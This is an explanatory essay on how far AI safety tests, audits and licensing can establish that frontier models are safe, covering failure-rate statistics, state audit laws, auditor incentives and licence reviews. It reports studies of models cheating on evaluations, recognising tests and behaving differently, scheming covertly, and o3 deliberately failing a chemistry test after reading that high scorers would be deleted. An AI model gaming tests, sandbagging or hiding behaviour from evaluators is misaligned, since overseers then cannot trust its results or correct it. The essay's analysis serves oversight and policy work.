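The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand clean trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in ten million uses. The true rate could be much lower, even zero, but the trials can't show that. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the trial counts for bounds of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The other rows follow from the same formula.

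| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 29 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

Whether 30,000 failures matter depends on how harmful each one is. A company could tolerate 30,000 rude replies, but a single working recipe for a pathogen might be a disaster. The bound can also be wrong. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates for AI regulation, warns that laws would have to accept some chance that a certified model's true failure rate exceeds the limit.

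Regulators can learn a lot from clean test results when the harm would be common. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for how much such results should change someone's mind. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's rate of harmful output is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5% of prompts. AdvBench, a public test, has 520 prompts. If none of them produces harmful output, she should be about 93% confident in the lower rate. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result should raise her confidence in the lower rate only from 50% to 56%. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, she would learn almost nothing.

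A more searching test can sometimes provide evidence that a longer one can't. Kaur imagines a team of attackers that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If this team fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. It would take about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts to provide as much evidence about a one-in-a-thousand harm. But if a team succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

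The 3/n rule also requires independent trials, and repeated attempts at one task may not be independent. Suppose testers write 20 scenarios and run each 50 times. If every repetition of a scenario turns out the same way, they effectively have 20 trials, and the upper bound is about 14% instead of 0.3%.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected reports from developers of zero or near-zero results. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks that the model could attempt 30 times each. A reported 0% can't bound the true rate unless the number of trials is also given. The problem is common in AI research. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare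 results.

Testers may also want to know whether they have missed some kinds of failure altogether. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that they keep testing until they can put a low enough upper bound on the chance that the next input will produce a kind of failure they haven't seen before. This is a sensible stopping rule, but in its basic form it assumes that every input comes independently from the same population. The testers still have to choose a population that resembles actual use.

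### When use differs from the test

An attacker searches for one request that works, so a 0.3% failure rate on a random sample of ordinary requests may be a poor predictor of the attacker's chance of success after thousands of attempts.

Users can also change what a model can do by connecting it to new tools. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) raised the possibility that a model could gain abilities it didn't have during testing by using other models released later. An accurate test result can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the model.

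Long tasks are hard to test many times. A thousand trials of a task that takes a model ten hours would need 10,000 hours of running time, and someone would have to check the results. Testers therefore tend to have the least evidence about long, independent work, where a model has the most opportunity to do something unexpected.

When METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended on how it scored cheating. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment. When METR counted cheating as failure, the horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to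 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours.

Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but it also removed all the data for several long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. That conclusion may well be correct, but METR's intended test could not have established it.

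UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports that every model it analysed attempted to cheat on cybersecurity tests. The rates for the five models ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. When testers asked about it afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI reviews its test records by hand and believes that successful cheating hasn't inflated its published results, but it expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve.

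Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, while poor elicitation makes it look less capable. A regulator can't simply add a safety margin to the score, because she doesn't know whether the score is too high or too low.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make safety tests misleading. If a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, extra trials give a more precise estimate of its behaviour under test but may provide no information about its behaviour elsewhere.

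According to O'Brien, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But the model mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Reading a model's output is therefore a poor way to tell how often it recognises tests.

Anthropic has also looked in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognized it was being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in about 26% of problems in a well-known coding test and 16% of a test for destructive actions, but in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. These signs alone don't prove that recognizing a test changed the model's behavior.

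Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI provided more direct evidence in September 2025. They studied scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. As Vishwarupe and colleagues describe, the researchers trained models not to scheme. Covert behaviour fell, but the models became more aware of being tested, so the researchers checked whether this awareness explained the improvement. Covert behaviour increased when they suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. At least part of the improvement therefore depended on awareness, so the low rate in tests didn't show that the rate would be equally low in ordinary use.

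Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example of how a model that recognises tests could pass one and still exceed a safety limit. The regulator allows scheming in up to 10% of runs, and the model schemes in 5% of test runs. If recognising the test reduces scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%, which is above the limit. Tests in which a model succeeds at a dangerous task don't have this weakness, because success shows that the model has the ability whether or not it recognised the test.

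A model that knows it is being tested can hide an ability as well as a tendency. In another experiment that O'Brien describes, OpenAI's o3 deliberately failed a chemistry test after reading a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that a legal duty to run evaluations is not enough if a model can conceal its capabilities from the evaluators.

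Reducing how often a model recognises that it is being tested may not help much either. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that different ways of thinking about a test affect a model's behaviour differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which form of awareness the testers measured.

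More realistic tests help. Souly and colleagues built simulations of ordinary coding work that models could barely distinguish from real use. But the models could still recognize the sabotage tests, partly because such high stakes are rare in real use.

### The audit gap

A model that hides a tendency in every test produces the same results as a model without it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) base their criticism of current rules on this problem in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Behavioural assurance means judging a model by its outputs. They accept it as evidence that a model has some ability, or that its errors don't fall too heavily on one group of people, but not as proof that a model has no hidden objective or will not deceive anyone. They call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders can't repeat the check or if the evidence is too weak to support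 it, though the claim may still be true.

Their "audit gap" is the difference between the access to a model that a rule's accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent testers can normally get. They rank access on five levels:

1. using the model,
2. reading documents about it,
3. seeing some of its internal workings,
4. having the full weights and training data,
5. having the legal powers of a state.

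They then colour-coded 21 governance instruments, including national laws, international agreements and voluntary standards. Green means independent testers can routinely check the claims involved. Amber means they could check them in part, or under special access arrangements, and red means they would need access they don't currently have. The full table has 16 amber entries, three red ones (including California's SB 53), one with no colour, and one that is partly green. The partly green entry is Singapore's AI Verify, which mostly covers things that tests of outputs can measure.

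This coding involves a lot of judgement, as Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text and used secondary sources for the rest. They gave SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act the same access level, but coded SB 53 red and Article 55 amber. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk. The red code depends on reading this requirement as a claim that developers can show the absence of hidden objectives and similar dangers. The paper also refers to four red entries, although its table contains three. Seth and Sankarapu both work at Lexsi Labs, an AI company that may have an interest in what regulators decide to require.

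The paper reports that recoding the five most disputed amber entries would not change the main finding, because there would still be no instrument that is green for every claim. The argument about identical records doesn't depend on the colours, so a reader who doubts them can still accept it.

One objection is that regulators already approve aircraft and medical devices without absolute proof. Developers could combine good tests with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft and medical devices fail much better than how frontier models fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions those products have to withstand. Nobody can yet describe the limits of a frontier model's behaviour as well.

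### Looking inside the model

Two models with identical outputs may still differ in their internal activity, the numbers they compute as they work. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise a pattern in those numbers. In *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to tell deceptive responses from honest ones. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

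That is a strong result, but rare deception would still be hard to find. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, the probe would flag at least 95 of the 100 deceptive responses in a million, along with about 10,000 honest ones. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. The researchers also had to know which responses were deceptive to measure the probe's accuracy, and nobody can know that for a kind of deception that hasn't been discovered yet.

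*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test of a broader investigation, in which one group trained a model to have a hidden objective and other teams tried to discover it. Seth and Sankarapu report that teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the training data. The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the tools and how much from the data.

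Internal tests can also help explain a failure. In *Refusal falls off a cliff*, Yin and colleagues (2025) used probes to study why some reasoning models comply with harmful requests. According to Seth and Sankarapu's description of the study, an internal signal associated with refusing dropped sharply shortly before the model answered. The answer alone would show that the safeguard had failed, but not that the model had been close to refusing.

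All three kinds of study need access that independent testers usually lack under current rules. The methods are also fragile. Researchers had high hopes for sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand, but in several studies the autoencoders did worse than simple probes at practical tasks. A developer might also train a model to produce the pattern that a probe looks for without making the model safer, which would make the probe's score another proxy for safety.

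Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which an outside verifier would repeat three tests on a specific claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The verifier would first use a probe to look for the internal pattern linked to refusal, then alter the parts of the model that seem responsible and check whether it stopped refusing. Finally, the verifier would compare the model with its version from before safety training to see whether the pattern emerged during that training. The probe and a smaller version of the second test are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Running all three tests securely is not yet practical for models with more than 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3.1. If the pilot failed, Seth and Sankarapu would want governments to ask developers for narrower claims rather than accept weaker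 evidence for the same ones.

### Stopping a release without proof of safety

A regulator can act on evidence that a model is dangerous even if tests can't prove that a model is safe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company is treating all three GPT-5.6 models as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and has added safeguards to match. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing, found rapid improvement in every area tested, with performance in some areas doubling every eight months. Findings like these can justify tighter security, restricted access or a delayed release.

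Testers can often identify a model that should not be released without stronger safeguards, which partly answers Westover and Sheffield's complaint that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. Testers have much more trouble showing that a model that passes is safe, so the complaint about a "stamp of approval" still has merit.

Even a good result can be hard to interpret. METR found overt cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that these faults had been detected, because more serious tendencies would probably have been detected too. But if a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thought that ordinary tests before release could not settle whether it had, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

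The legal effect of an inconclusive test depends on who has the burden of proof. If a developer may release a model unless someone demonstrates a danger, models with hidden dangers will be released. If the developer must instead show with 95% confidence that a catastrophic failure occurs less than once in a million uses, it needs about three million independent trials that resemble real use, with no such failure in any of them. No developer could run that many trials of long tasks, so the rule would effectively ban models that perform them.

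A regulator could impose restrictions when tests find early signs of a dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart warn that these signs may not come early enough, because a model could gain the ability that serves as a warning at the same time as the dangerous one. They regard a positive test as the latest point at which someone must act.

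## What does an audit establish?

Much of what the public knows about a frontier model's dangers comes from its developer, which usually chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results. An audit lets an outsider check some of this. The value of a clean report depends on the standard the auditor applied, what the developer let the auditor see, and who can act on the findings.

### An Illinois audit from start to finish

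Illinois was the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says this duty has "no analog in California or New York law". From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will need an audit every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out most of the process.

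The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer can hire a different firm the next year, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the client.

The auditor checks the developer against one section of the Act, which mainly requires developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, and how it manages the risks of internal deployment. The Act doesn't set the danger thresholds. An auditor can report that a developer ignored its own threshold for biological risk, but has no official figure to compare that threshold with if it seems too high.

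The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The Act doesn't mention access to the model.

No auditor can read everything, so the Act leaves room for sampling and requires the report to describe the method and the kind of information reviewed. Suppose a company made 200 safety decisions in a year, four of them improperly, and the auditor examines 20 at random. The chance of missing all four is

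(180 × 179 × 178 × 177) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 65%.

If the company had made 40 improper decisions, the chance of missing them all would be only about 1%. Sampling is good at exposing a careless company but much worse at finding the few bad decisions of a mostly careful one, and a single bad decision may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The calculation also no longer applies if the company picks the 20 files itself.

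The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the developer "substantially complied", explains any material deviations, recommends improvements and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The developer can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

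A bad audit report has no automatic effect. If it shows that the company broke its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The Act does not require the developer to withdraw the model or delay the next one. A developer can also release a model before an audit, so the public could use it for most of a year before an auditor looked at how the company had handled it.

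### Checking the company and checking the model

Illinois requires a compliance audit, which checks whether a company followed a rule or its own policy. A danger assessment examines whether the company's model could cause serious harm. A company might describe either one as "an independent audit" in a press release, but it can do well in a compliance audit even if its model could cause serious harm.

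Under a hypothetical framework, any model that answers more than 60% of a set of virology questions correctly needs extra safeguards. A new model scores 55%, and the company releases it without them. The compliance auditor finds that staff ran the test on time, the right committee reviewed the score, and the release followed the policy, so the company gets a clean report. But the auditor had no duty to check whether the questions left out the laboratory skills that matter most, whether the 60% threshold was too high, or whether the model deliberately answered some questions wrongly.

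Some invented figures show how little a clean compliance report may say about danger. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, that 90% of the developers with safe models pass a compliance audit, and that 80% of those with dangerous models pass too. After a clean report, the chance that the model is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 9%.

The audit has lowered the estimated chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 9%. If a danger assessment passes 95% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones, a clean result would bring the estimate down to about 3%. Even that reduction depends on the quality of the tests, which have trouble ruling out rare or hidden behaviour.

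A failed compliance audit is more informative. With the same figures, it would raise the estimated chance of a dangerous model from 10% to 18%, because companies that skip their own procedures are twice as likely to have one. Compliance audits also support danger assessments. An assessor who relies on the developer's test records needs to know that nobody left out the worst results, and auditors are good at checking records. Fear of an audit may also stop a company from skipping a test when a release is running late.

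### What the auditor can see

With ordinary access, an auditor types requests and reads the answers, as a customer would. When a dangerous request is refused, the refusal may have come from one of the separate filters that many companies put around their models. With access that bypasses the filters, the auditor can see what the model itself would do.

Auditors with access to a model's weights can retrain it and study its internal activity. But they need records and interviews to learn whether the company tested the model before its staff started using it, or whether an engineer objected to its release. A compliance auditor can do a good job with full records and little access to the model, but someone assessing how dangerous the model is needs deep access to it and would also benefit from the records.

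A narrow standard can therefore restrict auditors' access. Illinois entitles auditors to what they reasonably need for a compliance audit, and a developer could argue that auditors don't need the weights. There is some justification for this restriction, because each additional person with access to the weights increases the risk of a leak.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lowest level, auditors examine one system for a limited time and take much of the company's information on trust. At the middle levels, they see more of the company and rely less on its word. At the highest, they would check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company were trying to deceive them. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term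 goal for the most advanced of them.

The scale of assurance levels would help readers tell a two-week review from a serious investigation, since both can be called audits. Neither the Illinois Act nor the California laws on auditors require a stated level of assurance. Even a high level applies only to the question the audit examined, so auditors could establish with near certainty that a company followed its framework even if the framework's thresholds were far too high.

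### California regulates the auditors

Illinois requires audits but has no register of approved auditors. California has rules for auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the law that creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before they sell or conduct an audit the law covers. They must turn down work if they have an interest likely to impair their objectivity, and they can't negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. According to Mondaq, they also can't check their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client company. The state can remove auditors from the register for breaking these rules.

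The other law, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and any changes in its funding, but the report doesn't have to include what the IVO found at particular companies.

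An IVO could carry out danger assessments, but the audits that both laws define are compliance audits. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 813 covered both compliance with state law and assessment against an "advanced safety standard". The final definition covers only the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. For frontier developers, that law includes SB 53, which has them write their own safety frameworks.

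Legislators also weakened the legal reward for passing. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that a 2025 draft had private organisations certify models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The clause does not mention the audit's result, though a judge would presumably want to know that too.

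A developer with a bad audit report can keep its model on the market, since California didn't require the audit. The report might hurt the company in court, though, and that risk might discourage some companies from commissioning an audit that could produce a damaging report.

California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued on 18 September, could lead to stronger rules. It cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat their companies' security. Mondaq reports that the order brought the deadline for the IVO criteria forward to 1 May 2027 and gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend further measures. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the proposals, including one to station IVOs inside frontier companies to conduct regular audits and evaluations. Another would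 have developers' frameworks and risk assessments verified under standards that an IVO considers adequate. This second proposal might let an auditor reject a weak framework, which a compliance audit doesn't.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 that has four layers, as the National Law Review explains. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator checks again. An independent committee of the board reads both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

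The controls have to address dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as models that break into systems in unintended ways. These topics are closer to what a danger assessment would cover than anything in the two state schemes. But the auditor examines the controls, and the accord sets no technical standard for judging whether they are good enough. It also sets no qualifications for auditors and doesn't require their reports to be published. If an auditor finds a serious problem, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it, but the accord doesn't require the company to stop using the model in the meantime. No government agency supervises compliance, and a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty.

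The White House announced a timetable on 3 December (CNA, 2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by then. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled what the auditor is supposed to check.

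An early start might be useful because the auditor could point out gaps before the company settles its standards. But the auditor would then be checking controls it had helped design. California's ban on reviewing one's own work is meant to prevent this kind of conflict, and the accord has no such ban.

### Auditors who want to be hired again

All these arrangements let the developer choose and pay the auditor. The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate each bundle's safety. If an analyst refused to give a bundle the top rating, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency. The government certified the agencies, but their ratings still stopped matching the real risks. A strict agency would have lost customers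 immediately, while any punishment for bad ratings was years away and too small to threaten an agency's survival.

Scholl thinks private AI verifiers would likewise do the minimum the government demands and compete on speed and price. Customers may not push them to be stricter, because much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people who never bought it. The buyer of a building, by contrast, wants strict fire inspections because a fire could hurt them. Some AI customers might even prefer a developer with a lenient verifier, because that developer can release new features sooner.

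There are serious arguments for the proposal that Scholl criticises. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out an early version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies left to regulate themselves answer to nobody. Under their scheme, a government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must hire one of these regulators. The regulators compete to invent better and cheaper ways of checking models, and the government can revoke the licence of any that fail to achieve the outcomes it set.

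Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes a related scheme with IVOs, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. Scholl describes Fathom's version as weaker because developers join voluntarily, in return for some protection from lawsuits, and the verifiers can't impose meaningful penalties of their own. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says the arrangement would separate technical facts from political choices. Scholl doubts this, pointing out that good evidence that vaccines are safe hasn't kept them out of politics. Hadfield is now one of four experts advising on Newsom's order, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026).

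The threat of losing a licence is meant to answer the objection about incentives. It works well when failures are frequent enough for the government to notice, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose a careless verifier has five clients, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, while a careful verifier's five clients each have a 0.5% chance. If these chances are independent, the careless verifier has a 61% chance of going ten years without a disaster among its clients (0.99⁵⁰), and the careful one has a 78% chance. A government that judged them by disasters alone could easily license the wrong one. It could judge them by smaller incidents instead, but then it would have to know which of those predict disasters.

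The software trade group BSA, commenting on SB 813, wanted policymakers to establish where independent verification is needed before building a system to regulate the verifiers. It also argued that the credibility of any such system depends on the quality of the organisations doing the assessments. Scholl has a similar worry, though BSA has very different interests.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

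In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether changing who chooses and pays the auditor makes a difference. Certain factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, have to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, came under a reformed system, and the others went on hiring auditors as before.

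Under the reforms, each factory got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff then repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate they were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the reforms, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. The largest reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate readings.

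This is much better evidence than the story of the rating agencies, because the random assignment rules out most other explanations for the difference. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the results can't show how much each contributed. The auditors' reports also went to a regulator that could close a factory, a power that none of the three AI schemes provides.

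### Remedies that AI laws could adopt

The AI rules prohibit some obvious conflicts of interest, but none of them adopts any of the three main reforms from Gujarat.

| Remedy | Illinois Act | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer chooses the auditor | No | No | No |
| Payment from a central fund | No | No | No |
| Routine independent re-checks | No | No, though the state can investigate complaints | No |
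| Fee can't depend on the result | Yes | Yes, for IVOs | Not specified |
| Limits on the auditor's other interests | Financial interests | Financial, business and employment interests | Not specified |
| Auditor can lose official status | No | Yes | No |

Assigning auditors at random requires a list of qualified auditors, which California will have when its register opens. Paying them centrally requires a way to collect the money. Illinois already charges each large frontier developer a share of the cost of administering its Act, and it could collect auditors' fees the same way. A state with both a register and such a charge would have most of what it needs to assign and pay auditors this way.

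Scholl raises a difficulty with random assignment, which reformers also discussed for the rating agencies. If verifiers get clients by lottery, they no longer have to compete for them, and competition was supposed to make them improve their methods. The second year in Gujarat, when auditors earned more for being accurate, suggests a partial answer. A state could also give a larger share of assignments to the auditors that do best in re-checks, so that they compete to satisfy the state instead of the developer. Finding enough auditors may be harder, because few people outside the frontier companies have the expertise, and a developer will object to an auditor who also works for its rivals.

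Re-checks would work well for compliance audits. A second team could review a sample of the same files and see whether it reaches the same opinion. California already requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq. Repeating a test of a model is harder because the second team would need the same version of the model with the same tools and settings, and the developer may no longer run that version after an update.

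The Gujarat auditors also had an agreed quantity to measure. Anyone with the right instrument can check whether a chimney exceeds a particulate limit. Nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring the danger of a frontier model. If the virology test in the invented framework left out the skills that matter, an honest auditor would still report a score of 55%, and a second honest auditor re-checking it would report the same score.

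## Can a licence keep dangerous models out?

An Illinois auditor may report serious problems with a model that the public has already used for months. Under a licensing law, the developer would have needed permission first, and officials could have held the model back until they knew more. How much this helps depends on when the developer must apply and how often officials decide correctly.

### Four points at which to require a licence

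Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, suggests that a government could license hardware, training and deployment separately. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for a data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the model to customers. Some newer proposals also treat use inside the company as a separate step, giving officials four points at which they could refuse a licence.

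A hardware licence can stop a developer from gathering enough chips to train a frontier model. But officials have no model to examine at that stage, so they have to judge the buyer, and they need to know where the chips go after the sale. The United States already licenses exports of advanced AI chips, and its record shows how hard this is. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, faced allegations of helping to supply China with restricted chips, but Commerce didn't add it to its export blacklist until 23 November.

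A training licence is the best defence against theft, because officials can demand good security before there is anything to steal. Smith suggests secure facilities, limits on who can reach the model's weights, and programmes to catch insiders who might leak them. Officials have to decide whether to grant the licence based on the developer's plans and forecasts of the model's abilities. Tests during training can reveal a wrong forecast, and officials can then stop the run if the licence allows it.

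Officials can test a model once training ends. Requiring a licence for internal deployment can stop staff from connecting the model to the company's own systems or using it to build its successor. A release licence comes too late to prevent either. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That breach began during a test, so an internal deployment licence would also need conditions on how the developer tests the model.

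Officials have the most evidence when they decide whether to allow a release, including months of test results and a record of how the model behaved inside the company. Refusing a licence at that point can still prevent misuse by the public, but it can't undo a theft. Smith mentions a release licence with retroactive conditions, under which a developer could lose the right to sell a model that it had trained without proper security. That would give developers a strong reason to be careful.

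### One application from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that writes software and can work for hours without supervision. The developer's licence application contains test results for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, a report from outside evaluators, and a list of incidents during internal use. Smith would also require regular tests during training, which would show officials when a dangerous ability first appeared.

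The officials need a standard to compare this evidence with. They could use the definition of catastrophic risk in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), as introduced in July. It refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition is precise about the size of the harm but not its probability, so officials might disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is material.

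The evaluators report that the model gave no useful help with pathogens, but they can't tell whether it deliberately did badly on the cyber tests. Under a licence, the developer must show that the model is safe, so this uncertainty is a reason to refuse. If officials could only block models, this one could go on sale unless they first showed that it was dangerous.

The officials can approve the model with limits. They might let 50 vetted companies use it, with its most advanced cyber functions switched off, while the evaluators design better tests. Smith expects many models to show new capabilities and weaknesses after approval, so the licence would also require the developer to monitor what users ask for and what the model produces, and to report anything dangerous.

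If monitoring shows that users have found a way around the safeguards, officials can tighten the licence's conditions or withdraw it. If they withdraw it, the developer cuts off access, which works as long as the model runs only on the developer's servers. The law should also cover the developer's own copies. Otherwise, a developer that has lost its release licence could keep using the model for research.

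### How many dangerous models would get through

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models and 2% of them are dangerous. The review catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly refuses 10% of the safe ones.

| | Submitted | Approved | Refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Safe | 980 | 882 | 98 |
| Total | 1,000 | 886 | 114 |

Four of the 886 approved models, or about 0.45%, are dangerous. Without the licence, 2% would be, so the licence has cut the risk from each released model by 77%.

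The risk adds up over many models. If five companies each release two models a year, they reach 50 approvals in five years. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 is dangerous is

1 − (1 − 4/886)^50 ≈ 20%.

A licence review that catches 80% of dangerous models would cut the chance of a dangerous model being released from 64% to one in five. That is a large improvement, but far from a guarantee. To bring the chance down to 1%, the review would have to catch about 99% of dangerous models.

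These results also depend on how many of the submitted models are dangerous. If capabilities grow and that share rises from 2% to 20%, about 5% of the models approved by the same review will be dangerous, and the chance of at least one dangerous model in 50 approvals is 93%. A licensing agency could therefore have a good record with early models and a bad one with later models without becoming less competent.

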